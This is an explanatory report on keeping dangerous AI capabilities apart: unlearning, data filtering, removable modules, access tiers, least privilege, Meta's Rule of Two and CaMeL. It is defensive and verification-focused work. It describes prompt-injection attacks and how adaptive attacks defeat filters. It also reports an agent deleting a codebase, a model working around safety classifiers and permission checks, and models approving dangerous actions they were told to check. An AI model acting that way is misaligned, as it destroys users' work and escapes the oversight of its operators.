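# Keeping dangerous AI capabilities apart by technical means, and how outsiders could verify it

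## What it means to keep AI capabilities apart

Technical segregation of AI capabilities is a proposal for making AI less dangerous by preventing certain parts of AI systems from working together. Some serious harms require several things at once, such as expert knowledge of a hazardous field, the ability to carry out a long plan, and access to equipment. Companies and states (the operators) could still use each of these, but a binding agreement would require them to keep them apart with barriers in hardware, software or the trained model itself. Independent inspectors (the verifiers) would check that the barriers exist and work.

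### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a program that learned its task from data, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that somebody wrote out. Most of today's important models are neural networks. A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. During training, a program repeatedly scores the network's output and adjusts the weights to improve the score. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimates that training models such as the GPT and Claude series of that time took 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. Running the finished network to get an answer is called inference. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of additional training on a finished model. It changes the weights, so it can add or weaken a skill with a small fraction of the original computation.

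A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To be useful, it has to be part of a larger system with a user interface, filters, databases, tools such as a web browser, and connecting software called scaffolding. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draws the line between model and system at the trained parameters, or weights. A database that the system searches for extra material before answering is therefore a separate part of the system. Adapters make this line less clear. They are small sets of extra weights that engineers train and attach to a model whose own weights stay unchanged, so a new skill can be added as one small file.

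An agent is a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as compound software that contains one or more models and acts on the environment it operates in. That environment is often a web browser or a company's files, but it could be a laboratory bench with the right machinery attached.

Here, a component is any part of an AI system that an engineer could remove or isolate, such as a model, a module inside a model, a tool, a data store, a machine, or a network link. A capability is the ability to carry out a particular type of task, and it may depend on several components or be contained entirely in one. An interface is any route through which one component can pass information or commands to another. This definition must be broad enough to include a shared folder or a person who copies text from one screen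 to another.

Barriers between AI capabilities can be physical or logical. Physical separation relies on distance, hardware or a missing connection, so someone has to go and change something physical to remove it. Logical separation relies on software or permissions on shared hardware, and an administrator can usually undo it without touching the hardware.

Suppose a research institute runs a specialist biology model that only answers expert questions in the life sciences. A software company sells a general planning agent that breaks a goal into steps, tracks them for days and operates other programs. A contract laboratory owns robots that carry out experiments for customers who order over a network, with hardly any staff in the room. All three are lawful and in daily use. The agreement contains one forbidden combination, a set of components that it allows separately but not together. Nobody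 may connect the three so that the agent consults the biology model and sends work to the laboratory with no person deciding in between.

### Why removing one ingredient can be enough

A fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, and goes out when it loses any one of them. Similarly, if a harm requires three capabilities together, removing any one prevents it, and the other two can stay in use. Three capabilities can be present or absent in eight combinations, and segregation forbids only the one that includes all three. Much of the proposal's appeal is that it forbids less than a ban on a single capability would. A ban on biology models, for example, would forbid four combinations, including a biology model that a hospital researcher consults without an agent or robots.

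Keeping capabilities apart prevents a harm only if people cannot supply the missing capability themselves. A skilled technician can do by hand what the robots do, and a patient expert can plan without software. Where people can fill the gap, the barrier still helps by making the harm slower, more expensive and more dependent on recruiting accomplices, but it does not prevent it. The case for segregation is therefore strongest for harms in which the machine supplies something the would-be perpetrator could not get from people, such as rare expertise or a thousand experiments run without a witness.

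The usual alternative is to cap how strong any one capability may become, whatever it is connected to. Aguirre proposes caps too, set at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Such caps are comparatively easy to enforce because computation is easy to count and the machines that do it are scarce. He concedes that computation is a crude proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A fixed cap also becomes less strict over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same curve, the same performance would require about a hundredth as much computation after five years, and the cap would permit systems it was meant to exclude.

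A rule about combinations does not become outdated in that way, because it refers to which capabilities are combined. But it is much harder to write, because planning ability can't be counted the way arithmetic operations can. Someone still has to set a threshold for how good an agent must be at planning before that ability counts as part of a restricted combination.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

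Aguirre applies the reasoning about combined ingredients to AI as a whole. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people in every area, which he finds too vague to regulate. He therefore uses the three letters to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and gives fairly concrete tests for a "strong" degree of each. A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it handles tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

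He is not very worried about systems with only one of these properties. An auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is highly competent in one narrow and controllable way. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he accepts them if people make a serious effort to manage them. A self-driving car is autonomous and competent but narrow, so ordinary road regulation can continue to govern it. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous but have limited ability. A system he calls an oracle is general and highly intelligent but passive, answering questions and leaving action to people.

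He would keep out systems that combine all three properties, for two main reasons. The first is that this combination makes human beings so effective. At the time of writing he thought only humans had it, so a machine that had it could replace people entirely, whereas earlier software replaced tasks. The second is that people would lose control. In his account, they keep some control over a system that lacks any one of the properties. Narrow systems have a predictable scope, and passive ones tend to behave more predictably. But if a system acts independently across every field, at or above the level of the best experts, its overseers cannot understand or foresee what it will do.

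The bar is conditional when it comes to the details. Aguirre sorts systems into tiers, and only the computation caps trigger an outright prohibition.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
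| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bound on the risk, plus requirements such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either computation cap | Prohibition until states agree to lift the cap | The same |

The fourth row depends mostly on the word "guarantees". Aguirre uses it to mean a number for the probability of a failure, together with a reason to believe the number. He hopes mathematical proofs will supply such reasons, but today they work only for short programs and simple properties. Until that changes, a system strong in all three could hardly qualify. He also proposes a financial deterrent that legislators could enact sooner. Developers of such systems would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, while those who could show that a system lacked one of the three would face ordinary liability.

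Aguirre recommends composite systems, in which several limited parts work together in ways that people can follow, so that only the whole is both general and highly capable and people keep strict control of it. In the example, a scientist could use the planning agent to draft a programme of experiments, question the biology model herself, and have the laboratory's manager approve each run. The agreement forbids running the same chain without these people.

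The same three properties have since entered a document with many more names on it. In May 2026 more than a hundred participants from thirteen countries met in Singapore, among them academics, AI developers and staff of government safety institutes, and produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It reproduces Aguirre's diagram and describes systems with all three properties as the hardest to align or control. For each property it lists a line of research:

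- **Autonomy:** sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment where it has few ways of affecting the world. The motivating incident is from July 2025, when an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.
- **Generality:** machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in a chosen high-risk field after training, alongside careful selection of the training data beforehand.
- **Intelligence:** matching the system to the job, so that a simple or dangerous task does not get a more capable model than it needs.

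Some of the techniques only loosely match the properties they are paired with. Unlearning, for example, limits hazardous knowledge more than generality, because a model that has lost one hazardous field remains general in all others. The Consensus is a research agenda and does not propose a ban, and it acknowledges that these methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

A larger problem is that this scheme does not fully cover the biology example. The Consensus calls AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, easy to control because it is neither autonomous nor general. Those limits lower the risk of the system escaping human control, but they don't stop a person who controls it from using it to do harm. Aguirre allows for this in a note, suggesting that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. An agreement about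 combinations therefore has to name particular fields and equipment as well as the three general properties.

### When one model supplies everything

The main objection to keeping capabilities apart is that they no longer come separately. The model behind the planning agent has very likely learned a good deal of biology from its training text. If so, separating the agent from the institute's specialist model protects less than it seems to. Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. He suggests training models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would have to work inside the model, where the objection is strongest.

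A model's skills only partly determine what it can do in the world. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They separate it from agency, which depends partly on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy but little agency. Giving it a browser, a code interpreter and a file system would increase its agency, and requiring it to ask its user before continuing would reduce its autonomy. So even if a single model has both the biology knowledge and the planning skill, people can still decide whether to connect it to a laboratory and whether to require human approval for each order.

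Companies already govern agents this way. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) grade each agent separately on what it can do and what it may do. The capability grade limits the permission grade but does not otherwise determine it, just as an employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval. At the middle permission grade, an agent may carry out multi-step work if a person approves its actions, if it can reverse them, or if safeguards against the consequences are in place. The paper classes changes to a stored program as reversible and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. A robotic laboratory looks more like the chemical process, which suggests that a person should approve every run.

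*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reaches a similar position from a public policy perspective. Since nobody can yet say with confidence how a system's capabilities and tendencies translate into loss of control, it advises governments to act on what they can see and change: where a system operates, what tools and resources it can access, and what it has permission to do.

This reply holds best for a model that stays on its owner's servers. Once people can download the weights, anyone with a copy can decide what to connect it to. Even on the owner's servers, a permission is a setting that the owner can change, and the ExxonMobil scheme is a company's way of governing itself, so it doesn't have to convince a suspicious rival. Treaty drafters would also have to choose between two conflicting definitions. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a general model that must consult its user before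 every step has low autonomy. Under Aguirre's, it may already count as strong, because he includes systems that somebody could *easily make* autonomous and exempts passive systems only if they stay passive even under modest modification.

For segregation, Aguirre's seems the safer one to build on because it draws attention to reconnection time, which is how long an operator would need to join separated components into a working system. This matters because a barrier that takes a minute to remove can look the same during an inspection as one that takes a year.

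Current evaluations also blur this distinction. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy still test capability, when they should record how much user involvement an agent requires. A verifier who used those tests would learn what the planning agent can do but very little about what its operator lets it do.

### Where a barrier can stand

The deepest barrier is inside the model's weights. The software company could keep hazardous biology knowledge out of its agent's model, either by leaving it out of the training data or by removing it from the model after training. The agent would then have to get that knowledge from somewhere else. Every copy of the model would have this barrier, including stolen ones, but fine-tuning may restore the missing knowledge.

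A barrier can also stand between a model and its tools or data. It doesn't limit what the agent's model has learned, but the surrounding software gives the model no password for the institute's biology model and no way to place an order with the laboratory. Security engineers use a similar rule of thumb, the Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three risky permissions. Such barriers are mostly logical. They are cheap and precise, and the operator can lift them in minutes.

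The outermost barrier separates machines or organisations. The institute could keep its model on a computer with no network connection, and the laboratory could accept orders only from people who come to the building. Separate ownership also helps, because three organisations must then agree to join the parts, and any of them may refuse or report the request. This barrier is the easiest of these to inspect, because a verifier can see that a computer has no network cable. Checking a permission requires reading settings on a machine that the operator controls, and checking the weights requires questioning the model and judging whether it is really unable to answer.

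## Separating capabilities inside a model

A developer who wants to keep a capability away from a model's users can block it, try to erase it, never teach it, or confine it to a part of the network that engineers can remove. These approaches leave different things in the weights, which largely determines how long an operator, a customer or a thief would need to recover the capability.

### Refusals and access tiers

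The shallowest approach leaves the capability in the weights and controls who can use it. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers (separate programs that sort text into categories) on users' requests and the model's answers. An access tier loosens these controls for approved customers.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released two products that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests before release, confirms that the weights are identical. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for life scientists and security specialists whom Anthropic has vetted. At launch these were all in US organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic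 launches advanced Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 models*. Fable's safeguards can allow one part of a job and block another. For example, a user may have the model look for weaknesses in software, but not write the code that exploits them.

Because the two products have the same weights, comparing them shows unusually clearly how much such a barrier reduces performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to NewsBricks' *Anthropic Launches Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Models*. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote, although he finds no cybersecurity in the tasks. With the previous pair, in June 2026, Anthropic had a weaker model answer queries on some topics. It conceded in *Claude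 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

This barrier may work quite well against outsiders. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards). But an agreement also has to bind the operator, who can switch a customer from one tier to the other without changing the weights. Someone who stole the weights would also get the full capability without the classifiers.

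The tiers also restrict access less tightly than a list of vetted customers would imply. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for weaknesses, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every enterprise customer, so a verifier would have to examine such products as well as the list. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 took actions such as working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

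### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already been trained. The developer collects text from the field to be removed, usually called the forget set, and trains the model to do badly on it, while training on other text to preserve the rest of what the model knows. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about each next word in text from that field. Unlearning takes little compute because it does not repeat pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

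Unlearning mostly hides a capability instead of removing it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used RMU, a leading unlearning method, to try to remove its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture that was half biology. After 50 steps, which used about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text, it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had never been through unlearning.

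They also cite earlier studies in which unlearned knowledge came back through jailbreaks, rephrased questions, and even harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Such fine-tuning is a problem for an agreement because a customer could restore a forbidden capability by accident. Unlearning a capability shows only that the model no longer displays it under ordinary questioning. To find out whether the capability is still there, a verifier needs elicitation, which means seriously trying to bring it out with prompts, tools or further training.

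### Filtering the training data

Data filtering keeps the model from learning dangerous material. The developer runs a classifier over the training text, discards whatever it flags, and trains the model from scratch on the rest. Anyone who wants the capability then has to teach it to the model, which takes much longer than restoring a capability the weights still contain.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on open-weight models, which anyone can download, so developers can't rely on access tiers. The filtered models resisted attempts to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter's classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, so it removed over 8% of the training data. At those rates, for every 100 hazardous documents, the classifier misses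 2 and removes about 125 harmless ones. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) applied filtering to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues cite it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) as evidence that filtering removes such information very effectively.

The Wikipedia experiment shows that filtering withstands retraining much longer than unlearning does. Shilov and colleagues trained one model without the articles classed as biology (the weak filter) and another also without those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science (the strict filter). An attacker needed 85 million tokens of biology text to bring the weakly filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one, and 92 million for the strictly filtered model. Both figures are more than half of the roughly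 137 million tokens of biology in the full, unfiltered training set. That is a real obstacle for an amateur but a modest project for a state or a company that owns a biology library.

Filtering has two further weaknesses. The first is that documents get mislabeled, because hazardous passages can sit inside otherwise harmless text. Shilov and colleagues point to evidence that the number of hazardous documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Larger models train on more text, so they need a more accurate filter for the same protection.

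The second is cost. With filtering, each capability profile (the list of capabilities that a given version of a model is meant to have) needs its own training run from the beginning. The research institute wants a model with biology and the software company wants one without it, so filtering would require two full training runs.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the model train on the sensitive text but controls where in the network the learning happens. Ordinary training calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the network's error, then updates every weight. The list of these changes is called the gradient. With gradient routing, which weights are updated depends on the text's label.

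Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter variant, selective gradient masking. In the Wikipedia experiment it worked as follows:

1. Before training, they reserved a small part of every layer for biology: 1 of its 32 attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units (which process each word separately).
2. They labelled the biology articles as biology and a tenth of the others as non-biology, and left the rest unlabelled.
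3. Text with the biology label ran through the whole network, but the program set the gradient to zero everywhere outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part could learn from it.
4. Text with the non-biology label ran through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learned to work without it.
5. Unlabelled text ran through everything and could update everything.
6. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

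The unlabelled articles in step 5 may well contain biology, but in practice the rest of the model learns little of it. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change mainly that part, an effect researchers call absorption.

To measure this leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the part of the network meant to hold the Spanish. They had left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. If they had instead filtered the labelled Spanish out of the training data, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text. Leakage also shrank as the models grew from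 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

On Wikipedia, selective gradient masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter at any given level of general performance. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but needed 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

The method resisted fine-tuning only about as well as filtering did, however. The attacker needed 350 steps, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than the 325 for the weak one. Some of that resistance may have come from the model being slightly worse overall. The researchers also fine-tuned a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, when its general performance was at the same level, and the two models recovered biology knowledge in much the same way in the later stages. The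 method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labeling errors.

### Removable modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, extend the idea from one removable part to several. Roland and colleagues start from a transformer, the usual design for language models. Each of its layers contains a block called an MLP, which does much of the processing. They keep a large core block and add one small module per sensitive field. The output of the combined block is

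h_out = m_1·E_1(h_in) + m_2·E_2(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the block, E_1 is the core, and E_2 to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m_1 is always 1. Suppose E_2 holds virology and the other modules hold cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The research institute's version would have m_2 set to 1 and the other modules' switches set to 0, so the formula simplifies to E_1(h_in) + E_2(h_in). The software company's planning agent would use only E_1(h_in).

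During training, a batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only with a probability the developer chooses. General text always updates the core. The program occasionally switches on a random module during general text so that the core learns to work both with and without the modules.

To judge the results, Roland and colleagues use a measure called the compute ratio. It starts from the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token, and compares each model with an ordinary one (the baseline) trained on all the data:

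compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needs to reach the tested model's loss) / (training steps the baseline needs to reach its own final loss)

A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the baseline, and the ideal for a removed field is 0. One experiment used simple children's stories sorted by topic. GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines when the module for that topic was switched off. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, GRAM without the module predicted deadline stories about as well as the baseline did after 6,100 steps.

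The removal worked better than that score suggests, because a model that had never trained on deadline stories scored 0.65. A model can predict much of any story from general English, so a filtered model is a fairer comparison than zero. The effect is clearer in the generated text. The researchers gave the model the start of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise. The boy finds a small alien in his yard when the module for alien stories is on, but tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

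The averages over all topics in this experiment also show how the methods compare. The last column gives results after the researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
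| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column, while unlearning is almost completely undone. Adapters removed even more here, but they also made the model somewhat worse on the general stories.

How well GRAM separates capabilities depends heavily on the probability, chosen by the developer, that sensitive text updates the core. When Roland and colleagues never let it update the core, the removed topics scored 0.69, and 0.78 after fine-tuning. When they always let it, general performance improved, but the removed topics scored 0.89, and 0.97 after fine-tuning. A developer could therefore truthfully say it uses GRAM and still get hardly any separation, so a rule would have to specify the required separation as well as the method.

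The more realistic experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The researchers compared five capability profiles, one with the core alone and four with the core plus a single field. Filtering needed a separate training run for each profile. GRAM produced all five in one run that took the same compute as training the baseline, so it used a fifth as much compute as filtering.

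The saving would grow with more profiles, because four switches allow sixteen combinations. The virology score held steady when all the modules were on, even though the model had never trained that way. Adapters, by contrast, generally got worse when the researchers combined them.

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering came when half the training text had no labels. In this test of a 400-million-parameter model, filtering had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the model still learned the sensitive fields and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM let unlabelled text update the core and all the modules, and scored 0.60 on those fields with the modules off. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. Roland and colleagues had to change the sizes of the core and the modules to get this result, and they are not sure that absorption fully explains it. Still,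 nobody labels all of a large model's training text, so this test is probably the closest to real conditions.

### What a rule could rely on

An agreement could require an operator to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the model behind its planning agent. How much this would achieve depends on several limits, most of which Roland and colleagues state.

**Entangled capabilities.** Some capabilities share so much with others that no method can remove one and leave the rest intact. Making vaccines, for example, draws on much of the same knowledge as making biological weapons. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such overlaps in ordinary models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Switching off five attention heads cut performance on a skill such as mathematics by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact.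 But they also found "universal heads" that serve many skills, and the specialised heads could not perform a skill without the rest of the network.

Rule-makers can therefore require the removal of a whole field, such as virology, with more confidence than the removal of only its dangerous part, but the broader the field, the more legitimate work the operator gives up. Planning is harder to remove. A developer can label virology documents because the field has its own journals, but no comparable set of documents teaches planning, and a model probably learns it from all kinds of text. In the example, a developer might be able to remove biology from the agent, but has no obvious way to remove planning from the biology model.

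**Scale.** Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. As the models grew, their performance in the removed fields fell further behind the baseline, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The trend is favourable, but there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. The largest run took about 3 × 10^21 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). That is at least three thousand times fewer than Aguirre estimates for the GPT and Claude models of 2025.

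Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with size, but this finding deserves less weight because the simulated attacker always had the same 512 passages per field, about half a million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. A government that wanted the capability back would use more than that. Until someone repeats the work on a much larger model, an agreement could treat removal as one layer of protection, but it should not permit an otherwise forbidden connection because of it.

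**Post-training.** After pretraining, developers train their models further to follow instructions and behave well. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only before this stage and do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. A certificate issued at the end of pretraining would describe a model that nobody uses. The rule would have to apply to the finished model, and again after every update that changes its weights.

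The GRAM and gradient-masking results all report loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rather than whether the model can help someone do harm. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge.

The compute ratio can also make a small difference look large, because loss falls slowly late in training. If loss fell with the tenth root of the number of training steps, for instance, a ratio of 0.60 would mean a loss only about 5% above the baseline's. The ratio is useful for comparing methods but would make a poor legal threshold, since nobody knows which ratio corresponds to a model that can't guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. A rule would have to name tasks that the model must fail even when testers try hard to get it to succeed.

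Roland and colleagues showed that a module can be partly on. As they raised its weight from 0 to 1, the missing capability came back smoothly, and virology returned to 0.98 without retraining. This is convenient for a company that serves many kinds of customer, but it also means that a module that is merely switched off can be reconnected in seconds.

Deleting the module is safer, because even a stolen copy of the model would then lack it. The agreement would therefore have to require deletion from every copy the agent can use. It would also have to account for the complete version, which the operator will want to keep for its approved biologists. If that version is stored on a neighboring server, anyone with access to both servers can undo the separation by copying it across.

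Even perfectly removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights doesn't stop the model from using information it gets elsewhere. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that models trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their own method. An agent with no biology in its weights could also send questions to the institute's biology model and act on the answers, unless something outside the weights blocks communication between them.

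## Separating models from tools, data and networks

The barriers outside a model are in the software that connects it to tools and data, and in the network that connects its computer to others. Ordinary programs enforce these barriers with fixed rules, so the barriers depend on the operator behaving well but not on the model doing so.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. Engineers usually apply it through default-deny, which blocks everything not explicitly allowed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1975 paper and calls for developers to build it into agents from the start. An agent that writes up laboratory results, for example, could read one folder but would have no way to order an experiment.

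Separation of duties splits a sensitive operation so that nobody can both propose and approve it. In an accounts department, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. The principle works less well for AI agents, because they may be able to get approval from one another. At least one of the duties therefore has to go to a person or a program with fixed rules.

Instructing a model to ask before acting is a poor substitute for technical separation. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three commercial models to seek approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 cases five times. Together they allowed 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. These figures overstate the failure because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, reasoning that an unsupervised agent might grant its own request.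 The models' inconsistency is more damaging. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting that minimises randomness.

### The Rule of Two

Much of the work on limiting agents is meant to counter prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. A language model receives the user's request and this outside material as one stream of text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it follow only the user's instructions.

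Filters that look for hostile text have done badly. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers let attackers adapt to each defence, attacks on most of them succeeded more than 90% of the time.

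Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and limits the damage they can do. Within one session, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

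The worst attacks need all three, because a hostile instruction has to get in, reach something valuable and have an effect. Suppose a spam message contains an instruction for an email assistant to forward its user's inbox to a stranger. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, B by running it without a real inbox, or C by letting it write only to known recipients. Any one of these changes stops the attack, which is why Meta allows any two of the three.

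If a job needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's personal details, so it asks for approval before it books or pays. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, but only in one direction. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

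Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, so Meta recommends it as a supplement to least privilege.

Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every system that matters, so an agent without B can only change things in places such as a sealed test environment. Meta still replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is consistent, but it means the rule works only if the list of sensitive systems is complete. If a developer left the laboratory's ordering system off that list, the agent could read hostile text and order experiments unsupervised.

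A bigger problem for an agreement on segregation is that the Rule of Two protects users from outsiders, whereas the agreement has to protect other people from the users. Suppose the planning agent takes instructions only from its owner, consults the biology model and sends work to the laboratory. If its owner trusts the biology model's answers, the agent has B and C but not A. The Rule of Two would then let it run unattended, even though this is the combination the agreement forbids. Treaty drafters could copy the rule's simple form, but they would need a different list of properties.

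### How CaMeL controls where data goes

Some useful jobs need all three of Meta's properties, and people who must approve every step soon stop paying attention. CaMeL, which a team at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to make such jobs safer by tracking each piece of data. The name stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", where "capabilities" is an older computing term for permission tags attached to data, not a model's abilities.

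Suppose a scientist asks an agent to send the laboratory's manager the document she requested at their last meeting. Her address and the document's title are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the scientist's request but not the notes. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: open the notes, find the address and title, fetch the document, send it.
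2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and operates the tools. It stores the notes without showing them to the planning model.
3. To extract the address and title, the interpreter calls a quarantined model. This model reads the untrusted notes but has no tools, and it can only return the kind of value that the plan requests, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from other values inherit their tags, so the address counts as untrusted because the notes do.
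5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy check on the tool, the values it would receive and their tags. If the address is unfamiliar, it can refuse to send the document or ask the scientist.

The separation of the two models comes from a design Willison proposed in 2023. It prevents hostile text from changing the plan. The DeepMind team noticed that such text could still change a value within the plan, such as the recipient's address, so they added the tags and policy checks.

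The same mechanism could enforce part of an agreement quite precisely. The interpreter could tag everything that comes from the institute's biology model, and the ordering tool could reject any value with that tag unless a person had approved it. The agent could then use the biology model for a literature review and the laboratory for an unrelated job. It couldn't do both if the operator had to remove the model or the laboratory.

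Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in messaging, banking, travel and office work. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL is much more secure there than three simpler defences and loses comparatively little usefulness. But *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks.

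*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran 97 of the tasks without any attacks, using a small Anthropic model. CaMeL completed 49 and blocked at least 17 legitimate ones. Another 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted, though a stronger model might reduce these failures. CaMeL blocked at least 6 of the 16 banking tasks, whereas nearly all the failures in travel tasks came from bad plans.

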